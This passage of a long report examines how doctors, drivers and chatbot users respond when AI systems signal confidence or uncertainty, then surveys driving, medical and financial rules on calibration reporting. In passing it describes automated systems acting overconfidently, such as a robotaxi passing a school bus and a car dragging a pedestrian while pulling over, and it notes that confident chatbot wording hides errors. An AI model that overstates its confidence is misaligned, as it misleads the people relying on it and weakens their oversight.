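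Other experiments show a benefit. In a Dutch study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, AI support made detection more accurate by drawing attention to suspicious areas (Technology Networks, *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*). Whether AI helps therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong in the cases doctors see.

Preventing failures may also depend on whether doctors can check the AI's suggestion themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a display that shows similar past images with the same label as the AI's suggestion and leaves the comparison to the doctor. When the AI was right, radiologists were correct 65% of the time with this display, 60% with the bare suggestion and 50% with a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. When the AI was wrong, accuracy dropped to about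 the level of doctors working without the AI. This effect was much milder than in the mammogram experiment, and the paper suggests that the cases the AI got wrong may have been harder.

### Radiologists who underuse good advice

Doctors can also give a machine too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The published data from the project cover 227 radiologists and 324 cases. The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions made no difference on average.

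*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) points out that the AI's advice in this experiment was a probability. Showing the radiologists a number was therefore not enough. Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists moved their own estimates too little towards the AI's and wrongly treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves.

The second mistake can create false certainty. Suppose the initial chance of disease is 50%, and the radiologist and the AI each raise it to 70% after examining an X-ray. If their evidence were independent, the combined chance would be about 84%. But if both reacted to the same shadow, it is still 70%.

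These findings are consistent with the evidence of automation bias, because a group of doctors can give the AI too little weight on average and still follow it in cases where it is wrong. Trust also changes with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

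The rejection rate could mean that the radiologists learned the tool was good or that they stopped checking it carefully. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, both the doctor and the tool found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Those scans can't show whether the first diagnosis was wrong or treatment had dissolved the clot. Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all of them.

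### Choosing who decides

If people are this bad at combining their own judgement with a machine's, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using AI.

CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and its partners, automatically chooses whether to accept an AI's decision or defer to a clinician. Dvijotham and colleagues described it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. From past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, the system learns in which ranges of the score the AI was more reliable than the clinicians. For a new patient, it accepts the AI's decision if the score falls in one of those ranges and otherwise defers to a clinician. It doesn't need access to the image, and the score doesn't have to be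 calibrated because the system learns from outcomes.

On archived British mammograms, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These results come from simulations on old records, where clinicians had formed their opinions during ordinary work. Clinicians might decide differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases the machine could not resolve.

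MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings.

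Gommers and colleagues published the latest results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They compared the rates of cancers found between a clear screening and the next one, which were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This 12% difference could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The result is still good evidence that AI did not make screening substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

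MASAI allocates readings by risk rather than uncertainty, so it does not test what happens when a machine reports its uncertainty to people. A mammogram with an unmistakable tumour gets the highest score and two readers, although the AI's uncertainty is very low. A rule based on uncertainty, like the one in the Dutch-led screening study, would send the unclear cases to people and leave the obvious ones to the AI. The Swedish radiologists also saw marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of the allocation from that of the marks.

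### Showing drivers how well the car is coping

A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have only a few seconds, while a radiologist can look at an image for another minute. Several teams have used driving simulators to test whether continuously displaying the car's confidence helps drivers prepare to take over sooner.

| Experiment | Participants | Display | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
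| Helldin and colleagues (2013) | 59 | Bars showing how well the car could drive itself in snow | Faster takeovers, more time looking away from the road, lower trust |
| Beller and colleagues (2013) | 28 | A symbol that appeared when the system was uncertain | More time left before a collision when the system failed, higher trust |
| Kunze and colleagues (2019) | 34 | A stylised heartbeat with a number | Safer takeovers, higher workload, worse performance on a side task |

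In Helldin and colleagues' study, drivers who saw bars showing the car's confidence took over faster than those who didn't, despite spending more time looking at other things. They could apparently relax when the bars were high and pay attention when they fell. This divides attention efficiently if the display is right, but if the bars stay high when the car can't cope, drivers can be looking away when they need to take over.

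The researchers controlled both the simulated conditions and the signal, so all these displays worked as intended. The experiments therefore show how drivers respond to an accurate uncertainty signal, but they do not test whether a car can produce one. Tesla's late or missing visibility warnings suggest that producing one may be the harder part. Simulator participants also expect something to go wrong within the hour, while a commuter may go months without a failure.

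Drivers' trust in the system fell in one experiment and rose in the other, but they reacted better in both. So asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

The workload that Kunze and colleagues found is a drawback, because a visual display is useful only if the driver keeps glancing at it. A sound or seat vibration can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, but it conveys less detail and is more annoying if it happens often.

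### Doubt in a chatbot's answers

Chatbots express doubt in ordinary words, and people respond to those words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing earlier experiments, write that people tend to act on an answer that sounds confident even when it is wrong, and to double-check one that sounds hesitant even when it is right.

One of those experiments, by Kim and colleagues in 2024, had 404 participants answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

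The benefit of telling people that a machine is unsure depends on when the warning appears. If a chatbot hedged every answer, users could not tell which ones to check, and some would reject good advice.

Stated doubt is a more reliable guide to whether a model's answer is right than an explanation is. In 2025 Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

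Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice faults in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 online participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one kind of error into the rest. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and how much they would trust the system, on a scale of 1 to 7.

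| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| An important step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

When something had been omitted, only 39.4% of participants reported an error. Even that figure overstates how many noticed the omission, because 15.5% reported an error when there was none. Omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six models.

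Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half the participants would have reported an error after neutral wording, about 38% would have done so after confident wording. The wording had almost no effect on how much participants trusted the system. A company that asked users only about trust would therefore conclude that confident wording was harmless.

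Moral judgements often have no agreed answer, so errors in them are harder to spot than errors in arithmetic. But the researchers told people to look for an error, and someone skimming a chatbot's answer at work hasn't been told to. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would read more carefully if a wrong answer had serious consequences for them.

### Little evidence from trading desks

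Comparable experiments with professional traders are hard to find. The main evidence comes from individual cases, which have no comparison group. Goldman Sachs investigated its early warning signs in 2006, whereas JPMorgan's managers dismissed theirs and Knight's staff generally did not read theirs.

A radiologist gains nothing by ignoring an accurate warning, but a trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit may gain from keeping a risky position open despite one. This difference could matter a great deal, because a clearer report of uncertainty would not remove the trader's incentive.

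A firm could test this fairly easily by giving half its traders a forecast and the other half the same forecast with its range, then comparing the size of their positions. By Kelly's reasoning, the second group should take smaller positions when the range is wide. Firms may have run such tests, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### A number, words, a range, an alarm or a handover

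The best way to report uncertainty depends on who receives the report and how long that person has to act.

| Way of reporting | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The recipient can compare it with a decision threshold | It misleads if it is miscalibrated, and people combine it badly with what they already know |
| Words | Quick to read | People interpret the same words differently |
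| Range or short list | It shows what else could happen | It takes time to interpret, and a wide one may seem useless |
| Alarm | It reaches someone who is not watching | Repeated false alarms teach people to ignore it |
| Automatic handover | Nobody has to notice the doubt first | The recipient may be wrong, slow or busy |

In a 2012 weather forecasting experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if ice formed. Participants who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the forecast temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but participants did best when they received both the advice and the probability.

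That is encouraging for hospital scores, where staff face a similar choice between a minor precaution and a rare disaster. But the participants had an easier task than hospital staff, because they knew the exact costs and had no observations of their own to combine with the forecast.

Words such as "very likely" convey probability less precisely than they seem to. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a chance of more than 90%. In a 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues, most people surveyed across 24 countries took it to mean a considerably lower chance. If a chatbot wrote "very likely" for 95%, many readers would likewise think the chance was lower. In the same study, printing the number next to the words brought people's interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

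Short lists of possible answers can also help. In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) compared fixed-length lists with conformal lists, which are longer for harder cases. Participants were more accurate with the conformal lists, although both kinds contained the right answer equally often. They may have used the length of the list to judge where to take more care.

A driver with two seconds to react can't make much use of a list or a number. Only an alarm or an automatic response can work in that time, and the system should slow down by itself instead of waiting for a person to understand why. The Waymo car handled this well by stopping before it sent its question to the agent. This gave the agent time, but the answer was still wrong, which suggests that lack of time was not the only problem.

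### Alert fatigue and loss of practice

An alarm works only if people answer it. In 1995, Bliss and colleagues interrupted volunteers during a demanding task with alarms of varying reliability. About nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so if a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered roughly a quarter of them.

Answering alerts only as often as they are correct is a bad policy whenever a miss does serious harm. In the hourly test in Boston, the sepsis model produced 24 false alerts for every correct one, so 4% of its alerts were correct. A nurse who answered 4% of the alerts, without being able to tell which were correct, would miss 96% of the correct ones. If each alert is worth checking, she should answer all of them, and if not, the hospital should raise the threshold or turn the alerts off.

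Even a good warning system can make people less careful with the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who checks every case catches 60% of them, or 30. The machine then starts flagging its 200 most doubtful cases, which contain 35 of the errors. With more time for each flagged case, the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, or 28. If the reviewer stops looking at the other 800 cases, the total falls from 30 to 28. If the reviewer still glances at them and catches 30% of the remaining 15 errors, the total rises to about 32.5.

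In this invented example, the flags mainly let the reviewer do a fifth of the work for almost the same result. This is valuable where radiologists are scarce, and it resembles MASAI's finding on workload. But a hospital that introduced the flags to reduce errors would see little improvement, and could end up with more errors if its staff treated unflagged cases as safe.

Handing ordinary cases to a machine may also leave people worse at the difficult ones. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

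The study compared two periods and did not randomise the doctors, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is a problem for every deferral system, because the cases that are hardest for the machine will go to people who have lost practice on routine ones. Hospitals could limit the loss by having doctors read some routine cases without AI. This would use up some of the time that AI saves, but it would also let hospitals check whether their doctors' unaided skill was declining.

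## What do current rules require firms to report about uncertainty?

Companies and hospitals mostly choose for themselves whether to check a machine's calibration, or how well its stated confidence matches its record. Only one of the main rules in driving, medicine and finance requires this check. Banks that use their own models to set capital must count the days when losses exceed their value at risk (VaR), and they must hold more capital if there are too many such days. The other rules require crash reports, evidence of safety, information for users or automatic limits on what software can do.

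### Crash reports without confidence scores

Carmakers and robotaxi companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA since 2021. The current version of the rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies when an automated driving system, or driver assistance that controls both steering and speed, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

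A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies report many minor crashes monthly. A company that fails to report can face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

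The report form includes a question about whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. This is the closest the order comes to covering uncertainty, and a company can ask NHTSA to keep its answer confidential. The company does not have to report the software's confidence in any of its outputs before the crash.

Crash reports can't show whether a system is calibrated, because they leave out all the occasions when it was right and any errors that caused no collision. For example, the Waymo car that drove past a school bus in Austin hit nothing, so the order did not require a report.

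In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was, declining to add near misses, fleet mileage or more detail about operating conditions (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare companies, and notes that it can request more data when it investigates, as it did with Tesla in July.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The White House budget office, OMB, also lists an NHTSA plan to seek public comment on how to measure the safety of automated driving systems. The actions described in Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) mainly concern tires and vehicle lights and include neither plan.

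### The UN rules and the duty to fall back safely

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One aim was to avoid different rules in each country, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

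The forum produced two versions because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the European Union. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one is unlikely to apply before early 2027. The other version is a global technical regulation, which has no force in a country until written into national law. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, would have to do this.

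According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the technical regulation, *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor their vehicles after launch. They must also write a safety case, an argument that the system can safely do all of the driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that vehicles must carry equipment that can record safety-relevant data about the system's performance.

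The new rules build on earlier UN guidelines, which call for a system that recognises the limits of its operating conditions and responds safely when it reaches them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance for the new rules deals separately with normal, critical and failure situations. The guidance also covers the "mitigated risk condition", a stable state, usually a stop, that makes a crash less likely when a trip cannot continue.

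Requiring a car to fall back safely makes it act on uncertainty, which is more useful than requiring uncertainty to be reported. But this works only if the car detects that something is wrong, and a fallback can also do harm if the car misreads its surroundings. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged the woman while pulling over as a safety measure.

A manufacturer could include calibration results in its safety case, but GlobalAutoRegs does not list them among the main requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposals from October 2026 would add "leading safety performance indicators", measures that could reveal a problem before it causes a crash. A natural choice of indicator would be the share of fog banks that a car fails to recognise. Another proposal, from four countries and a European road-safety group, would require a car to stop handing over control and fall back if its user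 was not in a suitable state.

### What doctors must be able to see

Under American law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, still regulates AI that reads X-rays. To be exempt, software must also let doctors review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains.

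The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January. Independent review is meant to limit automation bias, the problem named in the title of the law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). But the review condition does not require developers to measure calibration or show uncertainty, so a doctor could check every input to a sepsis score and still not know that the score overstates the risk.

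In January 2025 the FDA published separate draft guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends that companies give confidence intervals with their test results and explain any calibration of the model's output. This is closer to uncertainty reporting, but a confidence interval only describes how precisely a test measured average performance. If a device detects 90% of tumours, with an interval of 87% to 93%, a doctor still can't tell whether it is likely to be wrong about the next patient. Companies can also choose not to follow FDA guidance, whether draft or final.

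### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law, and three of its articles bear on overconfidence in high-risk systems:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is, which measures the provider used, and what foreseeable circumstances could change its accuracy.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it.
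- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

None of the three articles requires a provider to measure calibration. A provider could report as its measure of accuracy the area under the curve (AUC), which ignores calibration. Technical standards could address this, because the Act encourages work on better ways to measure accuracy.

The high-risk category includes credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients and many medical devices. It does not include ordinary trading software, and cars mostly come under separate vehicle laws. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

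### Limits on orders and advice on models

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders with an abnormal price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

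The rule does not require brokers to report uncertainty, and it does not need to, because a limit blocks an oversized order whether the cause is a bad forecast or, as at Knight Capital, forgotten code. But each broker chooses its own "appropriate" limit, and a high one allows large losses. Limits on single orders also do little to stop a confident trader from building a large position over months.

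On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators issued new advice on models that forecast losses or prices. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened, for example by backtesting, and considering recalibration if the results drift. This comparison can amount to a calibration check for a model that gives probabilities or ranges.

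The guidance is not enforceable. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that failing to follow it will not "alone" lead to criticism from supervisors. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

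The new text covers uncertainty in less depth than the 2011 guidance it replaced. The old version advised that a range of outputs could signal a model's uncertainty better than a single figure and avoid "spurious precision". The new one uses the word "uncertainty" only once, in a warning about using a model outside its original purpose.

It also excludes simple rule-based software, which would probably include an order router like Knight's. It excludes generative and agentic AI as well, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that let a language model trade would have to rely on its own risk controls and on other rules. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information about how banks use AI.

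### Which rules require calibration?

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main demand | Must firms measure calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash-reporting order | In force | Reports after crashes | No |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted June 2026 | Safety case, testing, safe fallback and monitoring | Not among the main requirements |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Final, not binding | Advice whose basis a doctor can review | No |
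| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft published January 2025, not binding | Test results with confidence intervals | No, but they should explain any calibration |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | High-risk duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy figures, information for users and human oversight | No |
| SEC Market Access Rule | In force | Automatic limits on orders | No |
| US bank guidance on models | Issued April 2026, not binding | Comparison of outputs with outcomes | Recommended for some models, not required |
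| Basel standard for banks' own trading-risk models | Applied through national laws | Backtesting of VaR | Yes |

VaR is also the only item in the table that requires a firm to state its uncertainty as a number and have that number checked against results. Regulators can make this check because a bank has a profit or loss every day, whereas feedback in driving and medicine is less consistent.

### The case for making firms report uncertainty

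Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers should treat calibration as a basic part of evaluating language models, and Van Calster and colleagues argue similarly for medical risk scores. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2021), Bhatt and colleagues argue that people affected by a model's decisions need to know how uncertain it is as well as how it works. These are arguments for better practice more than for a law, but voluntary practice has been poor. The review of nine language-model families described earlier found no calibration figures in the developers' public reports.

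Consumer groups have concentrated on crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's safety work. The case for mandatory reporting seems even stronger for confidence scores, because only the company has them, whereas police and journalists can find out about a crash.

Banking provides some evidence that mandatory checks work. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that when banks had less capital, their losses exceeded their self-reported value at risk (VaR) more often in the following quarter. The banks seem to have understated their risk when honest reporting would have cost them most. Researchers could detect this only because the banks had to report a figure that others could compare with their losses.

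### Cost, gaming and false reassurance

Most official objections are about cost. NHTSA expects 9,574 crash reports and updates a year, at about two hours each. If adding confidence scores took another hour, total reporting time would rise by half, but only by about 87 hours a year for each of the 110 companies. Reporting enough data to measure calibration would take far more time, because companies would also have to record and score the predictions that turned out right.

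Short reporting deadlines also waste effort if nobody uses the reports promptly. NHTSA used to require companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. It extended the deadline to five days because companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

In medicine, Covington notes that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that its extra conditions had a weak legal basis and held back new products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA Commissioner Makary presented the 2026 revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI innovation, and that the agency did not ask for public comment first.

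A company could also game a calibration requirement. Suppose a car makes 99,000 predictions about empty roads with no calibration error and 1,000 about hidden pedestrians with an error of 20 percentage points. The average error is only 0.2 points, and the company could lower it further by driving more on empty roads. A regulator would have to specify which situations count and would need enough hard cases in each to measure the error.

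Penalties for understating uncertainty can lead firms to overstate it. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. Losses would have exceeded a correct 99% VaR on about 74 of those days, but they exceeded the banks' reported VaR on only two. Such excessive caution is safer than understating risk, but it makes VaR a poor guide to the banks' actual risk. A carmaker penalized only for missed hazards might similarly have its cars issue so many warnings that drivers stop paying attention.

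Perhaps the most serious objection is that people may treat a good figure as proof of safety. Taleb attacked value at risk (VaR) partly for this reason. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, gives a related warning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, describes the UN driving rules as the beginning of a framework that will evolve, not final proof that the technology works.

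A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to save a system's confidence scores and give them to investigators after a serious failure, but not to publish a calibration figure. Many hospitals already store their risk scores, and the UN rules require recording equipment in cars. Saved scores would not prevent the first crash, but they would let investigators find out whether the software had acted with high confidence or despite low confidence. Investigators could not establish this for the Cruise car that hit a bus in 2023.
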